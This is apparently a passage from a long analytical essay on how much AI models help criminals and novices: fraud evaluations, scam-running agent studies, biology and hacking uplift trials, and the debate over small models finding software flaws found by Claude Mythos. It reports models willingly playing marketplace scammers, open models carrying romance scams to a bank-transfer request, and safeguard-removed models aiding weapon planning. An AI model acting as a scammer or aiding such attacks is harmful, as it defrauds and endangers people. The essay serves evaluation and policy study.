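The blog post also says that the ready-to-use answers came "almost entirely" from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The published percentages allow a rough check of this claim. If all 14 models had supplied equal numbers of answers, the two uncensored ones would have produced a seventh of the total. Since 22.5% of their answers were ready to use, they would account for 3.2 percentage points of the overall 5.6% rate, a little over half. Their real share was probably smaller, because the researchers ran several of the closed models at more than one reasoning setting. The claim can be true only if most of the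 rest came from ordinary open-weight Mistral models and AISI counts their safeguards as weak. Either way, the other 12 models gave ready-to-use material in at least about 3% of their answers.

AISI's claim is a reasonable summary of the models as people could get them in 2025, but a poor guide to what happens when someone removes the refusals from a much larger open-weight model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that dangerous capability in the Llama family rises with model size once refusals are removed. The study tested biology, chemistry and hacking, but not fraud.

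Fraud could be different, because writing a warm message to a lonely person is much easier than answering a hard question about chemistry, and a small model may already do it about as well as anyone needs. If so, *c* would level off at a small model size, and safeguards would account for most of the difference. Nobody has shown this for fraud advice, though there is an obvious comparison that could show it.

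### The missing web search

The institute's summary says that most answers created the same level of risk as a basic internet search, but nobody in the study carried out the search. The paper explains that experts judged from experience what a search would have found, although AISI's research page describes the work as measuring help "relative to a standard web search baseline". Mai and colleagues list the lack of a real comparison as a limitation and say that one would strengthen the conclusions.

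The experts could have underrated or overrated the models' help. An experienced fraud investigator knows where to find information that a beginner would miss, and might give a model too little credit for supplying it. An expert might also overrate a well-organised answer whose contents are all on the first page of search results. Giving volunteers a search engine and the same 12 tasks would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

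The study also had no human participants acting as offenders, so it is a proxy evaluation and doesn't measure uplift. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a human uplift trial for hacking that AISI commissioned, with 157 participants. For romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI system with human operators and found that 46% of participants complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

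A further problem is that advice is worth little to a fraudster. At the rates in the study, someone would need four or five answers from an uncensored model to get one that was ready to use, and about 18 from the average model. If reading each answer takes two minutes of a person's time at $15 an hour, a usable answer costs about $2.20 from an uncensored model and $8.90 from the average one, with negligible computing costs for both. The fraudster pays the difference of less than $7 only once, so over 1,000 attempted scams that use the same material, it adds less than a cent to each.

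So even a fourfold difference in how often models give good advice would hardly change the profits of a fraud that someone repeats many times. Most of the cost of an established operation comes from talking to victims, often for weeks, and a model that only gives advice doesn't reduce that. The difference might matter more to a person who wouldn't otherwise have started.

### Models that run the scam

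AISI tested only text, although Mai and colleagues note that much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images and video. The test also left out agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software such as a browser or an email account. On the day of the announcement, MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) pointed out that agents were not covered. Two later studies had the models act as the scammer.

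*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten ordinary commercial models on a common second-hand marketplace fraud, in which a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee and sends nothing. Each model was asked to play the seller in 120 conversations, with no jailbreak or fictional cover story. Eight of the ten did so in almost every conversation. Overall, 61% of the conversations ended with the buyer paying in advance.

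The payments don't mean much, because the same model played the buyer, and a language model may be more gullible or more polite than a person. The sellers' willingness matters more, and it is hard to reconcile with AISI's description of safety-trained models as consistently refusing. One likely reason is that a marketplace seller's messages look like ordinary commerce, unlike a list of questions about evading detection. AISI's results support this explanation, since the models it tested helped more when the requests looked innocent.

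Romance scams are longer and harder to run. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) built a simulated online world with a dating site, a social network and email. They tested 19 models, ten times each, to see whether an agent could get from first contact to an email asking for a bank transfer. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that all 21 successful runs came from open models. The researchers programmed the simulated victims to comply, so the test measured whether a model was willing and able to carry out the steps, not whether a real person would fall for the scam.

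Closed frontier models generally failed because their safeguards stopped them, while very small models failed because they weren't capable enough to run the scam on their own. Medium-sized open models complied and were capable enough to run it.

This is the clearest evidence that capability matters for fraud. An 8-billion-parameter model could top AISI's ranking because the task was to write one answer at a time. Running a scam from start to finish requires keeping track of a plan across several websites, which models below a certain size, or at least a certain level of skill, can't do. Above that level, safeguards determined the outcome, much as AISI said. The size required will depend on the year, because small models keep improving. Even the models that succeeded were unreliable. If the successes had been spread evenly over just five open models, each would still have failed in more than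 half of its runs.

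## Novices with and without AI help

AISI's fraud study had experts judge what a beginner could have found by searching the web. In a human uplift trial, beginners do the searching themselves. If access to the model is assigned at random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and chance differences matter less as the groups get bigger. Ideally, the graders don't know whose work they are marking.

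Most published trials are about biology, because developers and governments worry a great deal about a model helping someone make a biological weapon. That worry has little to do with money, but these trials are some of the most careful measurements of how much a model helps a beginner, and a few compared a stronger model with a weaker one.

### Written biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The tasks were "dual-use", meaning that the knowledge could serve medicine or weapons, and "in silico", meaning that all the work happened on a computer. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could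 program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with or without models, and usually gave them a single long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

People in the model group could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. The internet-only group had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results.

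Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, or 12 percentage points. Both accuracies look low partly because many questions listed 4 to 10 statements, and participants got full credit only for picking out every true one.

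Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On a virology test, for example, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts did better on the fourth set, a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample, so the comparison may favor the novices.

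On one long virology task, models made no measurable difference. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that a model would otherwise have helped people find it. If they are right, uplift on such a task depends heavily on whether the control group already has the right source.

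The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using them. Using the models' own scores as a proxy would therefore have badly overstated what these people could do. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred more tended to score higher. Someone who can't judge an answer will sometimes overrule a correct one. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception, with novices using models scoring 27.8% and the best model alone scoring 21.1%. The novices' contribution to that result is hard to determine because a few of them had found the questions posted online.

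Refusals hardly affected the results. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but their conclusion that safeguards barely reduce dangerous use in realistic situations goes further than the evidence. The figure comes from an automated reading of what participants wrote, so anyone who didn't mention a refusal counts as having had no difficulty. The requests were also test questions in biology, which look legitimate. AISI found that models help much more with fraud when a request looks innocent, so a person who asked openly for help with a weapon might have been refused more often.

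For the question of scale, the main limitation is that participants could use all the models at once, so the results can't show whether a small model would have done as well. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through and made no significant difference, but only 11% of participants used it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus.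 The assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

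So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence about completion. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, after the fact, and estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

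Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group was ahead at 21. The models helped people start and make progress, but few reached the end.

The gap between a ratio of 3.4 on paper and 1.4 in the laboratory is probably real, although the ranges overlap slightly. The lower end of the range found by Zhang and colleagues corresponds to an accuracy ratio of about 2.4. Both trials used models of the same generation, and refusals are also unlikely to explain the gap because the laboratory trial ran with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

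A more likely reason is that the model's answer to a written task can be the finished product, which the participant only has to copy. In a laboratory, the participant still has to carry out the work, and some of the skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Novices also have trouble spotting wrong answers. In one task, the model group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but ordered the right materials no more often, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Such mistakes do more harm in a laboratory, where they can delay the work by days, than on a written task, where they only lose a mark.

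Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But the heaviest users didn't do significantly better at cell culture, so more prompting probably wouldn't have been enough. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

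The written trials are probably the better guide to most crimes committed for profit. A phishing email is ready to send once it is written, and an exploit runs on a computer. The laboratory result is a better guide to crimes that require skilled manual work.

### Stronger and weaker models

To learn whether a stronger model gives more uplift, researchers need to run the same trial with at least two models. Few companies have published human trials of any kind. Of seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had one to its name. (The count presumably covered current models, because Meta had published a trial the year before.)

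The closest thing to a test of scale is in the system card (technical report) that Anthropic published in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% (± 13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Both models ran without safeguards, so refusals don't explain the difference between them. Every participant still made errors serious enough to count as critical failures.

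Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the system card, though Vaccaro and colleagues list the number as not provided. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, the 21-point gap between the two models has a margin of about 17 points, so its interval only just excludes zero. If they are standard errors, a gap that size could easily be chance. Anthropic also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one it released. With those reservations, the result is evidence that the more expensive of two models from the same generation helped people more on a hard written task. It was enough to affect policy, as Anthropic ruled out the need for stricter safeguards for Sonnet 4 but couldn't do so for Opus 4.

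Anthropic has since run a harder trial with several models, which tested biologists with PhD-level training instead of novices. The biologists had to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Model | Published | People | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
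| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | – | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | April 2026 | none (5 runs) | – | 4.0 |

Errors fell overall, but people using Opus 4.6 made more of them than people using its predecessor. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.6 group had one day less. Time clearly matters in this trial. In the Anthropic system card for Opus 4.5, that model's group scored 34% higher on average than the Opus 4 group. But the Opus 4.5 group and its control group both had twice as long as their Opus 4 counterparts, and the control group also did better. Relative to their own control groups, the uplift ratios were 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and 1.82 for Opus 4, a difference of only 8%.

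Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 is fairer because both groups had the same time limit. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did better on average, but it calls only the improvement over the internet group significant, and that group had six people. The best protocol from each model had two critical errors. Some of the difference between the models may come from safeguards, because Anthropic says participants used a version of Mythos Preview trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and doesn't say the same of Opus 4.6. The five runs without any human did about as well as the biologists using the model, much as models alone had in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

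In a separate trial, 20 molecular biologists were asked to devise new biological workflows. Those with a model scored roughly twice as high as those without. Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but with so few participants, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

Grading is another source of doubt. Anthropic originally reported an uplift ratio of 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the weapon-planning trial. After Deloitte updated its scoring rules, the ratio fell to 1.53. That drop is more than three times the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70.

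By June 2026 Anthropic had reported an exercise on plant disease in which two-person teams that included general biologists and used Claude Mythos 5 outperformed teams with specialists in the subject. Anthropic thinks this suggests the model could replace specialist knowledge on some tasks. That is plausible, but the exercise compared generalists with specialists, so it doesn't show how well either would have done with an older or smaller model. Anthropic also says it couldn't test whether the designs would work.

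### Novices at hacking

Hacking trials are closer to crime for profit, and easier to score, because a participant either gets into the target system or doesn't. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran with its Llama 3 405B model. Sixty-two employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine and then an hour on a different challenge with the model as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports insignificant uplift for both experts and novices. Everyone used the model second, so the trial couldn't separate the model's effect from the effects of practice, tiredness or a harder second challenge.

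The trial that AISI commissioned from RAND was better designed. RAND randomly assigned half of its 157 participants to use leading models of 2025. The models' effect on completing whole attacks was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically skilled participants. Models helped mostly at the beginning, as in the Active Site laboratory. Refusals were more of a nuisance than in the biology trial. Half the participants with models met at least one, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

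*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studies low-skill attackers, known as script kiddies because they traditionally run code that others have written. Most of the study is a proxy evaluation. The researchers chose eight attacks that a novice could realistically attempt, divided them into steps, and tested the code that 10 models from four families produced for each step. Most of the models wrote functionally complete code and rarely refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini produced the code closest to being ready for use.

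GPT-5 Mini is the smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, so its place in the top group suggests that model size adds little on attacks this simple. The researchers chose tasks within a beginner's reach, and harder tasks might have shown a difference between the two models. The result fits the fraud study, where a very small model could also give usable advice one answer at a time.

Che and colleagues then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with model-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and did better on seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which treated each task as one data point, a randomly chosen person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming one without it (interval 46% to 72%). That interval includes 50%, so the code may have had no effect.

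The weakest participants gained most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. If the researchers identified them by their unaided scores, some of that gain would have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. RAND also found a larger effect among novices, though that finding is uncertain too.

These results went out of date quickly. RAND's participants worked with chatbots between September 2025 and January 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same challenges through Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own commands. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the improvement isn't due to scale alone. The earlier trial measured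 how well novices could follow a chatbot's advice, and within months they no longer needed to, because an agent could run the commands for them.

### Isolating the effect of scale

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks and found them too small and too inconsistent to compare. They list four without a sample size, four without numerical results, and only one with public data. Reported group sizes were often between 8 and 25 people, and some studies lacked a necessary comparison group. The studies also measured different things, including the accuracy of answers, the viability of a plan and the completion of a hacking challenge. A ratio of 2 between scores on a planning rubric is therefore hard to compare with a ratio of 2 in completed attacks.

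They recommend registering the analysis in advance and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters. They also want researchers who claim that a model makes no difference to show that any difference is too small to matter, which is a much stricter standard than failing to find one. They suggest a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect that matters. That threshold may suit weapons, but it is far too high for crime, because a fraudster whose success rate rises by half has good reason to switch models.

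A trial of the effect of model scale would need at least three groups: one with the internet only, one with a small model and one with a large model. The two models should share a developer, a design and a release date, as DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro do, and neither should refuse requests. All participants should have the same time, tools and training, and the same graders should mark all the work without knowing which group it came from. Running each model alone on the same tasks would show how far the participants improved on the model's own results or fell short of them.

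It would also need many more people than any trial described here. In the earlier invented example, 30% of novices succeed with the small model and 45% with the large one. To have a 95% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 270 people in each group, or just over 800 in all. If success were as rare as in the Active Site laboratory, telling 5% from 10% would take more than 700 people per group. Using partial scores would reduce these numbers, as would having each person attempt several tasks with different models, as long as the order is random.

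In studies of crime, the researchers should also record how much computing and participant time each success took, since the model that gives more uplift isn't always more profitable to use.

Both models would probably be obsolete by the time such a trial ended. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks. This would first require a series of trials with the same tasks and measures to establish how benchmark scores relate to uplift.

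## Small models and the software flaws that Claude Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to the companies and open-source developers in Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first, and wanted developers to fix important software before similar models became widely available. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

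The next day, Fort, the founder and chief scientist of the security firm AISLE, responded with *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He argued that small, cheap models could reproduce much of Mythos's analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, which works with models from several developers. If the argument is right, Mythos is little more help to a criminal looking for flaws than models anyone can download, and restricting it achieves less than Anthropic hoped.

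### Three tests on isolated code

AISLE tested the models with no human participants. For the first two tests, Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the piece of code that contained each one, and asked models in a single request whether the code was secure. The prompts included some background on what the code did.

The first flaw was in FreeBSD, a free operating system common in servers and network equipment. All eight models found it. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion active parameters and costs $0.11 per million tokens. (That is the price of output. Input costs $0.03.)

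The second flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It is much subtler, and the same eight models' grades ranged from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, described the code as robust.

The third test checked for false alarms. Fort gave more than 25 models a short, well-known training exercise that looks like a security flaw but is harmless. GPT-OSS-20b recognised that it was harmless, as did the open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all the GPT-4.1 models got it wrong. Fort describes the pattern as close to "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse.

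That description is too strong. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all passed, while several small models failed. DeepSeek R1 isn't small either, with 671 billion parameters in total. AISLE first ran the exercise in May 2025, so some of the large models that failed were already old when Fort published the results. The test also consists of only one piece of code, and some models' answers changed from run to run. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, passed once in three tries.

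Fort's broader claim is that capability is "jagged", so a model that leads on one security task may fail another. The evidence for this claim is better, and some of it comes from a competitor, Semgrep. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find a single type of flaw in web software. Mythos came 15th out of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run did better. The exact rank means little, because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it in a product that looks for many types of flaw at once. But a model that led by a wide margin at everything would be unlikely to finish near the bottom.

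Fort also asked models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he did not require them to build a working exploit, as the benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym do. He accepts that building exploits may depend more on frontier models. The dispute was therefore mostly about finding flaws, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it was good at both finding and exploiting them.

### The same code after the repair

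After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the FreeBSD code with the flaw repaired, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and on 9 April added results for six models, with three runs each on the flawed and the repaired code.

The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code. They also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code, often with a technically wrong argument. The table shows these results alongside those from the two earlier tests on which the models performed differently.

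| Model | OpenBSD flaw (grade) | Harmless exercise | Repaired FreeBSD code: correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | passed | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | failed | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | passed 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | passed 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | A− | passed | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | failed | 1 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 labelled the code "vulnerable" every time, whether or not it contained the flaw. Their verdicts were therefore uninformative, but their explanations were informative because they had correctly described the real flaw when it was present. Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably encouraged models to look for problems.

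Comparing the two GPT-OSS models is the closest thing to a clean test of size, because OpenAI released them together. The larger model did much better on the OpenBSD flaw and the repaired code, but worse on the harmless exercise. Results from so few pieces of code prove little, but they give little reason to think that size is irrelevant.

A high rate of false alarms becomes a serious problem when a model scans a lot of code. If one in 1,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code) has a flaw, a model that flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones would produce 666 false alarms for each real flaw. The rate is presumably lower on ordinary functions, because repaired code looks more suspicious than most code, but even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms per flaw.

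### Being shown the right code

Critics objected that AISLE had already done most of the work by finding the relevant code for the models. An operating system has millions of lines, and AISLE gave the models the right few dozen. In the OpenBSD test, it also told them what kind of behaviour to consider. Fort had listed both points as limitations in his original post and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

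Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the narrowing helped. Semgrep, which also sells code scanners, tried five models on the same two flaws, eight times each. When given the whole file, the models identified the right function as their main finding in only three of 80 attempts, and never described the flaw completely. When given only the function, the three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts. Results for the OpenBSD flaw improved less evenly. Claude Opus 4.6 got most of the explanation right in seven attempts and all of it in one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time.

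Isolating the code made a very large difference, even for expensive models. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when given the whole file. The experiment undermines AISLE's claim about small models, but it doesn't show that the publicly available large models were any better at searching.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a similar test on six flaws. They gave each of three models the right file and three attempts per flaw. The models could search and read the code, and a second stage reviewed their findings. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 produced the most candidate flaws, 21 compared with 16 for each of the others, but missed even the FreeBSD flaw it had spotted in AISLE's test.

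Kimi K2's full run cost $3.50, compared with $61 for GPT-5.5 and $88 for Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 therefore cost about $12 per rediscovered flaw, while no price per flaw can be calculated for Kimi K2. The models differ in age as well as size and price, because the versions of Kimi K2 and Claude Opus that David and Gervais used date from mid-2025. They label the Claude model "Opus 4.7", but the model identifier they give is for Opus 4. They count only the flaw they were looking for, so some of the other candidates may have been real.

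Fort responds to the objection by arguing that any good system narrows the search before asking a model whether particular code has a flaw. Anthropic's system narrowed it by having Claude rank the files in a project by how likely they were to contain flaws. It then started a separate agent on each promising file and had another agent review the reports. But the agents searching the files each received a whole file rather than a single function, and no hint about the type of flaw. A system can supply hints by asking about every known type of flaw in every function, but each extra question costs money and could produce a false alarm.

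Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* independently supports the idea that the system matters. In its test, a model first divided a file into sections, and separate agents then examined each one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs this way, although it had missed it every time in Semgrep's whole-file test. GPT-5.4 missed it in every run. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time.

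Vidoc Security, another vendor, tested only large models and chose files it knew contained flaws. It puts the cost at under $30 per file. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files, so examining all of them at that rate could cost up to $1 million. An attacker with less money would have to pick files carefully or use a much cheaper model.

### A scanner for the whole codebase

AISLE chose the cheaper model for nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple scanner that Fort described in mid-April in *System Over Model*. The scanner sends every file in a project through the same three steps. A model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws in a second request, and then tries to reject each finding over several rounds of sceptical review. The scanner can search the rest of the code for context, but it never runs the program. By default every step uses GPT-5.4 nano, which was then OpenAI's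 smallest and cheapest model.

Fort first repeated the FreeBSD test using the whole file, running each of six models three times on the flawed version and three times on the repaired one. The scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed file and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm on the repaired code every time in the earlier test, raised none in this one, but it missed the real flaw once. The review steps evidently removed many false alarms but caused a few missed flaws. However, the test counted only false alarms about this flaw, and a scanner can raise others elsewhere in the same file.

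Larger models did better on a less famous flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, while its cheaper versions, mini and nano, each found it in one. Fort had picked this flaw because the scanner detected it more reliably than the other flaws AISLE had discovered in OpenSSL, some of which no model found.

AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 7.5 million lines of code, without telling it where to look. The scan took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Fort says using the models cost under $100 in total, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws.

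The scan found real bugs that nobody had reported, but the confirmed ones were minor. Macklem (2026), who maintains the affected FreeBSD code, accepted the first report and agreed to commit a fix, but didn't think the bug had caused a serious problem. He thought a second bug was also unlikely to cause one. A third, a memory error about 26 years old, was potentially more important, and FreeBSD's security team was still investigating it when Fort published. Fort reports candidates from the OpenBSD scan but doesn't say that the scan found the subtle flaw from Anthropic's announcement.

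This answers part of the objection by showing that a very cheap model can search a large codebase and find a real flaw without anyone pointing it to the right place. It doesn't show that the model would find the flaws Mythos found, and a criminal would have had little use for the first two discoveries.

The $100 also leaves out the cost of people's time. If each of the 35 candidates took an hour to check at $50 an hour, the checking would have cost $1,750, over 17 times what the models cost. The browser-extension scan had a similar imbalance. At that rate, checking several hundred findings instead of 35 would have cost well over $10,000, and nobody knows how many real flaws were among those the team set aside.

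AISLE later pointed to stronger results from its full commercial system. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026. Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, notes that three credited AISLE and two credited Anthropic, whose famous FreeBSD flaw had appeared in an advisory in March. AISLE's discoveries were more serious than the scanner's first finds, since one could let an attacker on the same local network take over a machine. The advisories are evidence that a good system can compete with Anthropic's at finding flaws, but they don't show whether a small model would be enough, because Fort doesn't name the models AISLE used.

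### The cost of a false alarm

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that comparing prices per token, or even per report, misses most of the cost. "Bugonomics" is their name for the economics of finding, proving and fixing software flaws. Their basic measure is

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of running the model + cost of checking) / (number of reports × share that are real).

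A cheaper model costs less to run, but its reports can cost more to check if it produces more of them and fewer are real. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want to compare "total pipeline cost at a fixed quality target". The table makes this comparison with invented figures for two models that find the same 20 flaws, assuming each report costs $100 to check.

| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
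| Cost of running the model | $2,000 | $20 |
| Reports | 25 | 500 |
| Real flaws | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of checking | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Total cost | $4,500 | $50,020 |
| Cost per real flaw | $225 | $2,501 |

The cheap model costs a hundredth as much to run, but finding each flaw with it costs eleven times as much. It would be the better choice if it could find the 20 flaws with fewer than 45 reports, or if each check cost less than about $4. That price is realistic only if a machine does most of the checking.

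A machine can confirm some flaws. Anthropic's agents ran the software they were testing alongside a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. A report with a reproducible crash needs much less human judgement than one that only describes a suspicion. Carlini and Cheng's team says it had encountered no false positives using this method in FFmpeg, a video library. The method doesn't work as well for logic errors, such as a program showing one customer another's records, because nothing crashes.

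Even a genuine bug may not be worth much. Anthropic says all 112 reports it sent to Firefox from an earlier model were genuine bugs, but only 22 counted as security vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that half an hour to two hours of expert time per report would add $255 to $2,545 to the cost of each of those 22. The estimate rests on assumed hours and wages, since the companies published neither, but it shows that checking reports can easily cost as much as running a frontier model.

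Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck with Mythos. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May 2026 the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, and outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. About 91% of those reviewed were real. This partly answers a complaint in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. But Anthropic's policy was to filter the candidates and send the most severe for human review first, so the other 21,119 may be less reliable.

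Attackers have to check reports too, but they can often do it with less work. They can discard any report that doesn't quickly lead to a crash, and they can stop after finding one useful flaw. Defenders have to understand each report well enough to repair the code without breaking anything else, and if they stop after one flaw, the others remain.

### Cheap models in an unguided search

Fort's economic argument is that wide coverage makes up for lower intelligence, so that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere beat one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, provide a better test of this than anything published in April. They gave seven newer models the same 12 components of Windows, without source code or any hint of where the flaws were. Each model could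 write up to three million tokens per component and, for every flaw it reported, had to supply a program that crashed the system. An automated judge reran the crashes and removed duplicates.

The table shows six of the models. The last column, which isn't from the study, adds the $100 per report from the invented example to show how the cost of checking would change the comparison.

| Model | Reports | Distinct flaws | Model cost | Model cost per flaw | Cost per flaw with checking |
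|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 | $156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 | $291 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 19 | $208 | $11 | $137 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 | $379 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 | $586 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 4 | $92 | $23 | $198 |

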